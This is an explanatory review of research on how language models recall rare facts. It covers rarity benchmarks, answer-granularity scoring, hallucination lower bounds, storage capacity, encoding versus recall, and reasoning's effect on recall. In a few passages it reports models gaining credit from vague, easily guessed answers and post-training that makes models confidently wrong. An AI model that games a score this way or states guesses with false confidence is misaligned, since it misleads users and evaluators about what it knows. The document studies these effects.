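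The kind of question changes along with the tier, so the results don't establish that rarity makes questions hard. The first two tiers consist mostly of general-knowledge questions written by GPT-5 and include none about computer scientists, while half the questions in tiers 5 and 7 are about computer scientists. The computer scientist questions need two correct parts, so a model could do worse on them for reasons other than the person's obscurity.

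### Which people and places models know

Citations and page views provide a check on the tiers because they don't depend on any model's answers. To use them, Li calculated a recognition rate for each question, the share of models that answered it correctly, with partial credit for researchers. The rates for computer scientists come from 140 models:

| Citations | Researchers | Average recognition rate |
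|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 36 | 7% |
| 100–499 | 78 | 16% |
| 500–999 | 47 | 24% |
| 1,000–4,999 | 111 | 38% |
| 5,000–9,999 | 41 | 52% |
| 10,000 or more | 32 | 59% |

The rank correlation between citations and recognition is 0.575. Median citations also fall across the tiers, from 6,859 per researcher in tier 3 to 325 in tier 7. The h-index, the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each, correlates with recognition about as strongly. Together, the two measures explain only about 35% of the variation in recognition.

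Researchers with few citations are almost always unknown to most models, and so are many highly cited ones. No one with fewer than 50 citations has a recognition rate above 15%, while many people with more than 10,000 are below 25%. Some of those high counts are wrong because the OpenAlex database credited the researcher with the work of a namesake in another field.

Names also affect recognition. At similar citation counts, models recognize researchers with distinctive names 45% of the time, compared with 23% for those with common East Asian surnames and very short or abbreviated given names. A model trained on text about several people with the same name may have trouble matching each person to their work. The groups may also differ in other ways, such as how much English-language text discusses their work.

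Models also seem more likely to recognize people associated with something that has a well-known name. Psaras, who works on the file-sharing system IPFS, has 318 citations but a recognition rate of 69%. Tri Dao, known for FlashAttention, a method that speeds up language models, has about 3,000 citations and a recognition rate of 100%. Tutorials, documentation and blog posts about such tools often name the people behind them, which gives a model more chances to learn the connection.

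Li reports recognition rates of at least 86% for every researcher with a Wikipedia page or a tool that has at least 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with an average of 34% for other researchers with similar citation counts. The explanation is plausible, but it rests largely on a close look at 20 researchers, and the effect of the tool is hard to separate from the researcher's general fame.

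Recognition rates also vary by research field. They average 44% for specialists in programming languages but only 18% for those in computer architecture, although the latter have slightly more citations on average. Li suggests that some fields produce more tutorials and course materials, but did not measure this.

For institutions and places, page views predict recognition better than the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the subject. The correlation with recognition is 0.77 for page views, which were available for 78 questions, and 0.50 for language editions across all 557 questions. The number of language editions adds no predictive power beyond page views. These figures aren't comparable with the correlation of about 0.4 on PopQA, which concerns single answers.

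Models recognize institutions and places founded between 1900 and 1950 most often, at 40%, compared with about 25% for those founded before 1800 or after 2000. The oldest may have left fewer digital records, and people have had less time to write about the newest.

This evidence depends partly on the sorting. Li chose candidates for each tier partly by page views or citations, then moved or dropped those whose results with the landmark models didn't fit. Dropping exceptions could make the correlations look stronger than they would be in a random sample. But Kandpal and colleagues found the same relationship without using models to sort their questions, as did the PopQA study. We can therefore safely conclude that accuracy falls as subjects get rarer, but the exact shape of the fall in this test is much less certain.

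### Abstentions and the size of closed models

Scoring abstentions as zero puts cautious models at a disadvantage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73% overall, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, only 51%. In tier 5, the older model gets 77% right and abstains on 15%, while the newer one gets 15% right and abstains on 85%. Claude Opus scores also fall, from 74% for version 4.6 to 68% for 4.7 and 62% for 4.8, and the later versions abstain more. Sonnet 4 may well know many of the facts it declines to give, but we can't tell how many from its abstentions.

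The marking may favor Claude in another way. Sturb and LawrenceC found that in the hardest tiers, Claude models received full credit on the questions about researchers roughly 16 percentage points more often than other developers' models typically did. They suggest that Claude tends to write longer answers with more supporting details, so it is more likely to mention one that the judge accepts.

These problems matter especially for the test's original purpose, estimating the size of models whose developers keep it secret. Solving the line's equation for N gives about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The first version gave about 9.7 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC got about 1.5 trillion from the same data after they removed 131 doubtful questions and stopped raising negative tier scores to zero. They warn against relying on their figure too.

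In a reply to their analysis, Li agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days. The July version drops the penalty for wrong answers, so it no longer has negative scores to adjust. The accuracy figures for each tier don't depend on the size estimates.

### No clear gain at equal size since 2023

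On many tests of reasoning, small models now do as well as much larger ones did a few years ago. According to one estimate, known as the densing law, the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves every 3.5 months. If that applied to factual knowledge, waiting 3.5 months for a newer model of the same size would improve scores as much as doubling the model's size. Doubling adds about 4.5 points on this test (14.9 × log₁₀ 2), so scores at a given size would rise by about 1.3 points a month.

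To check this, Li fitted the scores of 100 open models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, to their size and release date. At equal size, scores rose by only 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Similar analyses of published benchmark results found a rise of about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require reasoning, but only 0.03 on SimpleQA, based on ten models.

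The finding held up when Sturb and LawrenceC tested it on the first version of the data. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, left out the open landmark models, and scored the tiers with and without the adjustment for negative scores. The monthly change stayed within 0.4 points of zero in every case. They also note that the densing law was never meant to cover factual recall, so the result limits the law's scope but doesn't disprove it.

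A small improvement is still possible, since the upper end of the confidence interval is almost 4 points a year, about a quarter of the gain from a tenfold increase in size. If newer models abstain more often, their scores would also understate what they have learned. And because the data start in late 2023, they would miss any earlier improvement at the same size since BLOOM in 2022. But while small models have improved rapidly on reasoning tests, they have not improved comparably on rare facts. A new small model will probably know roughly as many rare facts as an older model of the same size, and far fewer than a larger one.

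## How the detail requested changes the chance of a correct answer

A model that knows a subject well can still get particular details about it wrong. To study this, a tester keeps the subject fixed and asks about a different attribute, or about the same attribute more precisely. The evidence on precision is fairly direct, because a tester can mark a single reply at several levels of detail. The evidence on attributes is weaker, because most studies compare groups of similar subjects instead of asking several questions about each subject.

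### Names and founding years

Li compared questions from the seven-tier test that ask for the name of an institution or place with those that ask for its founding year. The table gives the average share of models that answered correctly, with subjects split into three groups by how many Wikipedia language editions cover them.

| Language editions | Questions | Names | Years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
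| 1–5 | 126 | 30% | 26% | 4 points |
| 6–15 | 127 | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| 16 or more | 39 | 73% | 47% | 26 points |

Models do better on names in all three groups, and the gap widens as subjects become more prominent. Li's explanation is that accuracy on a fact depends on how many training documents state that particular fact and connect it to the right subject. Most texts about a famous bridge leave out its opening year, so extra fame helps models much more with the name than with the year.

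Li did not count those documents. Kandpal and colleagues counted similar ones and found that a subject's fame didn't predict accuracy when very few documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. This supports the explanation, though their questions were different and their models older.

The 26-point gap is unreliable. The top group has only 39 questions, so if they are split evenly between names and years, each percentage is based on about 20 questions. Models also did worse on years in the top group than in the middle one. The explanation doesn't predict this, because extra fame should help a little with years too. Li doesn't say whether the name and year questions cover the same subjects. The top group may contain more subjects with difficult dates.

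Models also answered between 37% and 47% of questions about years wrongly, compared with less than 1% of questions about capitals. Li points out that any plausible four-digit number can serve as a guess. But the contrast probably exaggerates the effect of the kind of fact requested, because capitals are easy for other reasons. Li's example, the capital of Norway, is in the easiest tier.

### Journals, museums, bridges and towns

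Some kinds of subject are easier than their number of language editions would suggest. Li measured the difference between the share of models that answered correctly and the share predicted from language editions. The table gives this difference in percentage points, with each figure based on 20 to 60 questions.

| Subject | Names | Founding or opening years |
|---|---|---|
| Journals | +22 | +20 |
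| Universities | +12 | +12 |
| Museums | −12 | −10 |
| Sports clubs | – | −14 |
| Bridges | – | −22 |
| Towns and other places | – | −31 |

Accuracy on founding years differs by 51 points between journals and places, after allowing for prominence. Li attributes this gap to the kinds of text that mention them. Every citation of an article names the journal and gives a year. A town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page, while most other texts mention the town in connection with weather, sport or transport.

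This explanation is plausible for towns, but it fits the figures for journals less well. A citation gives the year of the article, not the year the journal began, although a model could sometimes work out the founding year from the volume number. For journals, universities and museums, names and years also differ from the prediction by almost the same amount. The advantage therefore seems to come more from the kind of subject than from the attribute. The number of language editions may be a poor guide to how much people write about journals.

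Many towns also have more than one defensible founding date, such as the date of first settlement or of incorporation, so some answers marked wrong may match another source.

### Directors, performers and birthplaces

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models to name the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players. All six did best on directors and worst on birthplaces. ChatGPT, tested in a 2023 GPT-3.5 version, got 94% of directors, 72% of performers and 35% of birthplaces right. Llama 3 8B got 72%, 36% and 13%.

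The films were better known than the songs and players, which explains part of the difference. But the songs and players were about equally well known. Among the questions ChatGPT answered correctly, the median song had articles in 10 language editions of Wikipedia and the median player had articles in 9. Among the questions it got wrong, both medians were 7.

The questions differed in how many Wikipedia articles mentioned the subject and the answer together. For questions ChatGPT got right, the median was 17 articles for a song and its performer, but only 3 for a player and his birthplace. For those it got wrong, the medians were 7 and 1. These counts measure an attribute's rarity better than the frequency of a relation in a database, which made little consistent difference to accuracy in the study by Sun and colleagues. The counts fit the idea that a model needs mentions of each particular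 fact to learn it, although songs and basketball players differ in many other ways.

Ni and colleagues also propose that a fact is easier to learn when it makes up a large part of what people write about the subject. They call this share relation specificity, and calculate it by dividing the number of articles that mention both subject and answer by the subject's popularity. To test the idea, they grouped questions with similar numbers of shared articles and split each group in half by relation specificity. Accuracy was higher in the half with higher relation specificity.

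This probably adds little information beyond the count of shared articles. If two questions have exactly the same count, the more specific one must have the less popular subject. Yet in the same study, models generally did better on questions about more popular subjects, after the researchers allowed for shared articles and the popularity of the answer. Both results can hold if each group covered a wide range of counts, because the more specific half of a group would then tend to have more shared articles too.

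Ni and colleagues also examined the models' wrong answers. In roughly 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's errors, depending on the relation, the answer it gave was better known than the correct one. They interpret this as a general attraction to popular names, but a wrong answer picked at random would also be better known about half the time. For the other five models, the figure was 48% to 64% for directors and 44% to 60% for performers, which is close to chance. ChatGPT's wrong directors were usually more obscure than the correct ones, with a median of 5 language editions compared with 21.

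The evidence is much stronger for birthplaces, where the other five models named a city better known than the correct one in 69% to 79% of their errors. ChatGPT's wrong cities had a median of 186 language editions, compared with 75 for the correct ones, and it named only about 13 different cities per 100 wrong answers. When models have little information about a player, they seem to default to a short list of big cities.

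### Answers at several levels of detail

Most short-answer tests accept a single correct answer for each question, usually the most precise one available. Yona and colleagues introduced GRANOLA QA (short for "granularity of labels"), a marking method that uses a list of correct answers for each question, from most to least specific. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England.

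The researchers made 12,452 such questions by extending the older EntityQuestions test. The language model PaLM 2 wrote the coarser answers using short descriptions from Wikidata, and each question's list has 2.9 answers on average. When the researchers checked 124 questions by hand, all the answers were true, though a few were uninformative or in the wrong order.

A reply gets two scores. Its accuracy is 1 if it matches any answer on the list, and 0 otherwise. Its informativeness depends on i, the position of the finest answer it matches:

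Informativeness = exp(−λ(i − 1))

The most specific answer scores 1, and the tester chooses λ to set how quickly the score falls as answers become less specific. If λ is 0.69, each step down the list halves the score, so "Essex" scores 0.5 and "England" scores 0.25. A reply that matches none of the listed answers scores 0.

Models rarely give coarse answers on their own, even when they are unsure of the details. When Yona and colleagues repeatedly asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born, it gave March 22, May 19 and August 15, always in 1958. The year was right and all three dates were wrong. Their method, decoding with response aggregation (DRAG), uses this kind of agreement in two steps:

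1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A language model reads the answers and gives the most specific reply consistent with all of them, or abstains if they have nothing meaningful in common.

For Bils, the result would be "1958".

Accepting coarse answers raised PaLM 2's accuracy by about 5 points with ordinary decoding and by nearly 20 points with DRAG. Each gain comes from marking the same replies in two ways, so the 20 points don't measure DRAG's advantage over ordinary decoding.

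However, DRAG reduced the medium-sized PaLM 2's errors from about 50% of the questions with ordinary decoding to between 35% and 37%. Other methods that let the model abstain reduced errors to about the same level, but it then abstained on as many as 20% of the questions, compared with 7% with DRAG. Most of the difference came from coarse correct answers, which made up about 20% of DRAG's replies.

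When only the most detailed answers counted as correct, accuracy fell steeply as subjects became more obscure. When coarser answers also counted and the model used DRAG, accuracy leveled off. Yona and colleagues conclude that models contain some knowledge of rare subjects, but in less detail.

The researchers acknowledge that guessing could produce the same pattern, since a person's name often suggests their country of birth. The experiment doesn't distinguish such guesses from knowledge, and it tested only PaLM 2, a model family from 2023.

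### Scoring detail without a list

*Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fine an answer is from its wording alone, which avoids the work of writing coarser answers for every question. It uses a language model trained to represent words as points in a space, with general concepts near the center and specific ones further out. A second program combines a word's distance from the center with its relation to 999 fixed reference points and gives a score from 0 (finest) to 100 (coarsest). For longer texts, it averages the scores of the names and noun phrases. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82.

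The score correctly ordered 89% of pairs of answers to the same question, and 84% of pairs across all questions. The researchers then asked several open models 16,689 questions from four benchmarks and scored the answer keys, with lower scores meaning more specific answers. The keys averaged 59 when models were right and 46 when they were wrong, so errors were more common when the key was more specific.

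Average accuracy was 8% on SimpleQA and 43% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. SimpleQA has more precise answer keys, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways, and SimpleQA is hard by design, so the gap is only weak evidence that precision causes errors. The difference in score between a model's reply and the key was only a modest predictor of failure, with an AUC of 0.62. Given one correct and one failed reply, it would identify the failed one 62% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

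### One date marked by day, year and decade

Dates allow a cleaner comparison between levels of detail, because a full date contains every less specific answer, such as the year. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) tested four open models on when and where famous people were born and died. Gemma 4 31B, the largest, said that the film director David Lean died on April 20, 1991, but he died on April 16 of that year. It also said that the chemist Harold Urey was born on January 29, 1898, but he was born on April 29, 1893.

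| Level at which the reply is marked | Lean: April 20, 1991 | Urey: January 29, 1898 | Value of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Wrong | Wrong | 1.00 |
| Year | Right | Wrong | 0.54 |
| Decade | Right | Right | 0.36 |

The last column comes from a formula that rewards an answer for how far it narrows down the date. If u is the length in years of the period that the answer names, its value is:

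G = log(1000 / u) / log(1000 / (1/365))

The formula starts from a period of a thousand years and gives full marks for the exact day. Naming the year reduces the possibilities by a factor of 1,000, and naming the decade reduces them by a factor of 100. A wrong answer scores −1 at any level of detail, and an abstention scores 0.

A test that accepts only full dates would mark both replies wrong, although Gemma was just four days out on Lean's death. The more cautious answer "April 1991" would not have earned credit either, because it would count as not attempted under the SimpleQA definitions. Neither grade would show that the model had the right month.

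Marking only the year would give the model credit for the part of Lean's date it got right, but the score would not show that the day was wrong. A tester who wants to know what the model has learned can reasonably ignore the day, but the reply is still wrong for someone who needs the date for an obituary.

The best level at which to answer depends on the model's chances at each level. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of getting the day right, 90% for the year and 98% for the decade. Its expected scores are:

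- Day: 0.40 × 1.00 − 0.60 = −0.20
- Year: 0.90 × 0.54 − 0.10 ≈ 0.39
- Decade: 0.98 × 0.36 − 0.02 ≈ 0.33

The model should give only the year unless its chance of getting the day right is above about 69%. This threshold depends on the penalty for wrong answers, and would fall to 49% if they scored zero.

### Shortening answers and training models to do it

The same study shows how often a model gives the wrong date but the right year. Ellinger and Groh removed all detail finer than a given level from the models' replies and marked them again. They also trained each model to choose the level itself. The table gives accuracy on dates, with the average score under the scheme above in parentheses.

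| Model | Original replies | Shortened replies | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 14% (−0.74) | 87% (0.03) | 56% (0.03) |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% (−0.24) | 75% (0.15) | 70% (0.30) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61% (0.20) | 84% (0.29) | 70% (0.38) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% (−0.03) | 83% (0.30) | 63% (0.16) |

The shortened replies give only the century for LFM2.5 and only the year for the three larger models. Shortening can't make a correct answer wrong, so accuracy could only rise or stay the same, but the rise was large. Of the date questions that the three larger models had failed, 59% to 67% became correct when only the year counted. This comparison is the clearest evidence here that the precision requested affects accuracy, because the subject, the attribute and the reply all stay the same.

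Part of the rise comes from how answers were graded. For some historical figures, the reference gives only a year or a century, and the researchers marked any more precise answer wrong because they couldn't verify it. They also chose the level of detail for each model after seeing which level scored best on the test. The largest model tested has 31 billion parameters, so the results don't show how often the strongest current models make this kind of error.

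To train the model, the researchers sampled 20 replies to each question about a person and looked for the most specific answer that at least 16 of them supported. If most replies gave different days in 1879, the model learned to answer "1879". If too few replies agreed even on a general answer, it learned to say that it didn't know. The researchers added a small number of questions from the GRANOLA set, on which the model had to rank the correct answer above 20 alternatives.

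Training worked best for Ministral and Qwen. On dates, it cut the share of questions Ministral got wrong from about 61% to 10%, though the model then abstained on about 20%. On places, Ministral's errors fell from 56% to 6%, but it abstained on about 62% of the questions and its accuracy dropped from 44% to 32%. If errors had scored zero instead of −1, training would have lowered the average score on places for all four models.

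For Gemma, cutting every date down to the year worked better than training. Neither method is likely to help when a model consistently gives the wrong year. All 20 of Gemma's sampled replies about Urey's birth supported 1898, and after training it answered "1898", which is still wrong.

### Credit for vague answers

LFM2.5 had the opposite problem. Reducing its answers to the century raised its accuracy from 14% to 87%, but its average score was barely above zero because a century gives so little information. The decade of Urey's birth is not much harder to guess than the century, since anyone who knew that he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1934 could probably place his birth within a decade or two.

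Similar guesses can earn credit on other kinds of question. When Ellinger and Groh asked who wrote the *Henriade*, LFM2.5 originally named Jean Racine. After training, it answered "a French author", which could be guessed from the French title alone. The correct answer is Voltaire, but the new reply counts as correct because the list of accepted answers includes "a French writer".

After training, LFM2.5's accuracy rose from 7% to 38% and Qwen's from 20% to 53% on four kinds of question left out of the training, including questions about authors and spouses. Some of that gain must come from answers like this one. The researchers also compared the models with generic replies such as "an author", ranking correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above wrong answers. The generic replies won more often than they lost against every model, before and after training, because they are almost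 always true.

Yona and colleagues tried to leave out answers that anyone could give from the wording of the question alone, such as "Earth" for a birthplace. But a model can still guess a coarse answer from hints in a person's name or a book's title. Coarse answers are good evidence of knowledge only if the model gets them right more often than someone guessing from those hints would.

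## Facts never stored and facts stored but not recalled

A model that gets a rare fact wrong may never have learned it, or may have stored it and failed to recall it. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases. Calderon and colleagues give the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that fails to name Oasis may know nothing about the gig, or it may have stored the fact and might still answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played. More training text or a larger model should help with missing facts. If the model has stored the fact, it needs a better way to retrieve it.

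### Facts missing from the training text

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Further training, called post-training, then turns it into a chatbot. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that a base model will get some facts wrong even if its training text contains no errors. The minimum error rate depends on how many facts appear in that text only once.

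Birthdays are a convenient example because nobody can work one out from other facts. Imagine the training text as a list of N entries about people, in which well-known people appear more often. Some entries give the person's birthday and others say that it is unknown. The model then has to complete new entries of the same kind. The proof has four steps:

1. Estimate how often a new entry will give a birthday that isn't on the list. If someone removes a random entry, its birthday will be missing from the rest of the list only if no other entry gives it. The share of entries with a one-off birthday is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next entry gives a new one. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which builds on an idea of Alan Turing's.
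2. Training teaches the model nothing about the missing birthdays. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats them as if someone drew them at random after training had finished. Any rule for telling the true dates from false ones will then be wrong half the time on average.
3. A model that can't tell true statements from false ones will also write false ones. Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a true-or-false test by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They show that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice the error rate of this test.
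4. If 20% of new entries give a missing birthday, the test is wrong on half of those, or 10% of all entries. Doubling this gives a minimum error rate of about 20%, the same as the share of one-off birthdays.

The full result includes some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

Error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of one-off entries and E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question. The last term, δ, is small if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur in the training text.

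If there are 100 million entries, 20% of them are one-offs, each birthday has 364 possible wrong dates, and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.180, or 18%. With only a million entries it would be about 8%, because the allowance subtracted for chance variation is larger in a smaller sample. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that comes close to the minimum by memorizing every birthday on the list and guessing the others at random. In the larger example, its error rate would be at most about 20%.

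That model gets every one-off birthday right. The one-offs only indicate how many other facts are missing from the text, and the unavoidable errors are about those missing facts. The error rate is also an average that gives more weight to well-known people. A test made up mostly of obscure questions would cover more missing facts than ordinary text does, so a base model should do worse on it than s suggests.

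The result is about base models because learning to predict the next word tends to make a model calibrated. If the training text usually gives a birthday for obscure people, a calibrated model will usually give one too, whether or not it has seen the right date. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, and its δ would be so large that the minimum would fall to zero. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, which is why OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, but tests that reward guessing discourage abstaining.

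The proof also assumes that answers follow no pattern, that there is only one way to write each answer, and that the training text consists of examples like the test questions. Kalai and colleagues concede that the last assumption is unrealistic, but they expect even more errors when it fails. The first assumption fits birthdays well, but not facts that are easy to guess, such as nationalities.

Language models can also give unreliable answers even when few of the relevant facts appear only once in the training data. For example, they often invent references, even though texts usually mention a publication in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

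### How many facts fit in a model

Even a large model cannot store a fact that is missing from its training text, and it may also fail to store facts that the text contains. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much models can store by training them on short biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Because Allen-Zhu and Li had generated these facts at random, they could calculate how many bits a model must have stored to reach its level of accuracy.

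The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact came up 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it came up 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter by training small models on random strings. The two estimates come from different data and training, so treating them as a range is safer. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) also stresses that measured capacity depends heavily on how many times each fact appears in training.

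At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. An exact date takes 17 to 18 bits, so the model could store about 800 million dates, or 400 million if each appeared only 100 times in training.

Junk text in the training data reduces this capacity much further. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20, which would leave room for only about 20 million dates. For facts seen 1,000 times, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Labeling the useful text with a source name, such as wikipedia.org, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

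A model can have plenty of capacity overall and still store rare facts badly. The experiments probably understate the problem for the deepest questions, because many real facts appear far fewer than 100 times. Li cites a less optimistic estimate that storing every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters, even if the model saw the data 100 times.

### Testing whether a model has stored a fact

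Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile to find out whether models have stored the facts they get wrong. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the facts from a sample of 10,000 pages, leaving out any that were easy to guess or likely to change, and wrote questions about each one. The researchers dropped a fact if a check using web search found any of its questions ambiguous.

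Each fact has ten questions. Two test encoding, which means having the fact stored. Both give the model the Wikipedia text that precedes the answer, typically about 100 words. In one, the model has to continue the text, and the other ends with a question. Four more questions leave out the text and test whether the model knows the fact. Two of these are direct, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two are reversed, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions.

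Thirteen models answered each question eight times without reasoning and eight times with it. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable replies are correct. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either encoding question without reasoning, and as known if it passes all four knowledge questions. This gives five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with reasoning |
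|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with reasoning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34%. Small models had encoded fewer of the facts. The version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters had failed to encode 85% of them, and the version with 27 billion had failed to encode 23%.

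Rarity affected recall much more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points, compared with a 21-point gap in direct recall. Multiplying its encoding and recall rates shows that the model had stored and could directly recall about 84% of all facts from popular pages and 60% of those from rarely viewed ones. If it had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones, that 60% would have risen only to about 63%.

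The scoring probably explains part of the difference between these gaps. A model has to pass only one of two questions for a fact to count as encoded, but all four for it to count as known. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any question about a popular fact and an 80% chance for a rare one, with each question independent of the others. It would pass at least one of two questions for 99% of popular facts and 96% of rare ones, a gap of 3 points. It would pass all four for 66% and 41%, a gap of 25 points. The real effect is smaller because questions about the same fact are not independent.

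The encoding questions also give the model a lot of help. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models reproduce more of their training text when they are larger, when the text appears more often in training and when the prompt includes more of it. A hundred words from the original article may lead the model to reproduce a sentence that it could not use in any other setting. The text may also contain clues that help a model guess the answer, although the selection process was meant to avoid this.

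The reversed questions are better evidence that recall is a separate problem from storage. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had encoded when the question was direct and 74% when it was reversed. On the multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. The models could often recognize an answer they had failed to produce, though a correct choice can also be a good guess.

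### What reasoning recovers

Reasoning before answering improves models' results on WikiProfile, even though its facts don't require several steps of logic. By reasoning, models trained to do so recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already encoded.

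With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recovered about 73% of the popular facts it had first failed to recall and 55% of the rare ones. Reasoning still narrowed the gap between popular and rare facts because the model had more rare facts left to recover.

Li found that reasoning helped much less on the seven-tier test. Across 30 models tested with and without reasoning, the average gain was 2.3 points, and only 18 models improved. The changes ranged from a loss of 11 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The benefit was largest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7.

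The two results use different scales. If a model directly recalls 70% of its stored facts, recovering half of the rest adds only 15 percentage points. Li's average also includes two easy tiers on which most models have little room to improve, and some models abstain more when they reason. But the difference is large even for the same model. With reasoning, GPT-5 gained 12 points on WikiProfile's direct questions and 19 on the reversed ones, compared with less than 1 point on Li's test, although the two studies may not have turned reasoning off in the same way. The most likely remaining explanation is that Li's harder tiers contain more facts that the models never stored.

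In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps with simple facts. They tested two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3 32B on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and on EntityQuestions. Each model answered every question up to 100 times, and the researchers measured the share of questions with at least one correct answer. Reasoning raised this share in every comparison, and in some cases nearly doubled it. This suggests the models had stored more facts than their usual answers showed, but a user who gets only one answer can't tell whether it is correct.

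Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. With one attempt per question, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the filler on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Normal reasoning reached 27.9% and 56.9%. The filler therefore produced at least three quarters of the single-attempt gain, but it fell further behind normal reasoning when the model had many attempts. Very long filler made the results worse.

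Listing related facts can also help a model recall an answer. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that gave away the answer and showed the model the rest of the list with reasoning turned off. It answered correctly again, but failed when given filler text of the same length instead.

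This method works well only if the related facts are right. On EntityQuestions, 71% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 32% when at least one was wrong. Most of that difference exists because harder questions lead to more errors in both the related facts and the answers. When Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question, the difference was much smaller, but false facts still made a wrong answer more likely. The method is likely to be least reliable for obscure subjects, because the related facts tend to be obscure too.

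Models may also be able to recall more facts by reasoning better than they do now. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that four reasoning models recall facts better when a prompt tells them to think step by step. Further training with rewards for correct answers also improved recall. Tests of current models may therefore underestimate how many stored facts they could recall.

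### How post-training affects errors on rare facts

Reasoning can make a stored fact easier to reach, but other kinds of post-training may make errors harder to detect. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on about 22,000 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. For each answer, they averaged the probabilities that the model gave to its successive words or parts of words. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if this average was at least 95%.

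The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. On PopQA, these errors were concentrated among subjects with between 10 and 10,000 monthly page views. Confident correct answers also increased, but by much less. For Mistral 7B, about 4% of the base model's confident answers were wrong, compared with 25% after post-training.

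Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points in all five pairs. Some of these changes may come from the chat format, since the base models received example questions and answers instead. When the researchers gave both versions of three models the same kind of prompt, the post-trained versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors. The counts for the same model vary between experiments, so the increase is more certain than its exact size.

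These results fit the theory that base models are roughly calibrated. When a base model lacked a fact, it usually gave its wrong answer a low probability, so a user or another program could filter it out. Post-training could have replaced those answers with abstentions, but here it made many of them more confident. The confident errors were also stable. In 68% of cases, the model repeated the same wrong answer in all ten additional replies the researchers sampled.

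Huang and colleagues also looked for the correct answers inside the models. When a model was confidently wrong, the correct answer was rarely among its highly rated candidates, and probes trained on its internal activity found no sign that it had stored the answer elsewhere. This suggests that many of these errors involve facts the models never stored, which would fit the high rate of encoding failures in small Gemma models. The results don't rule out stored facts that only a longer prompt would bring back, and the study didn't test the largest models.

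### Whether the two explanations conflict

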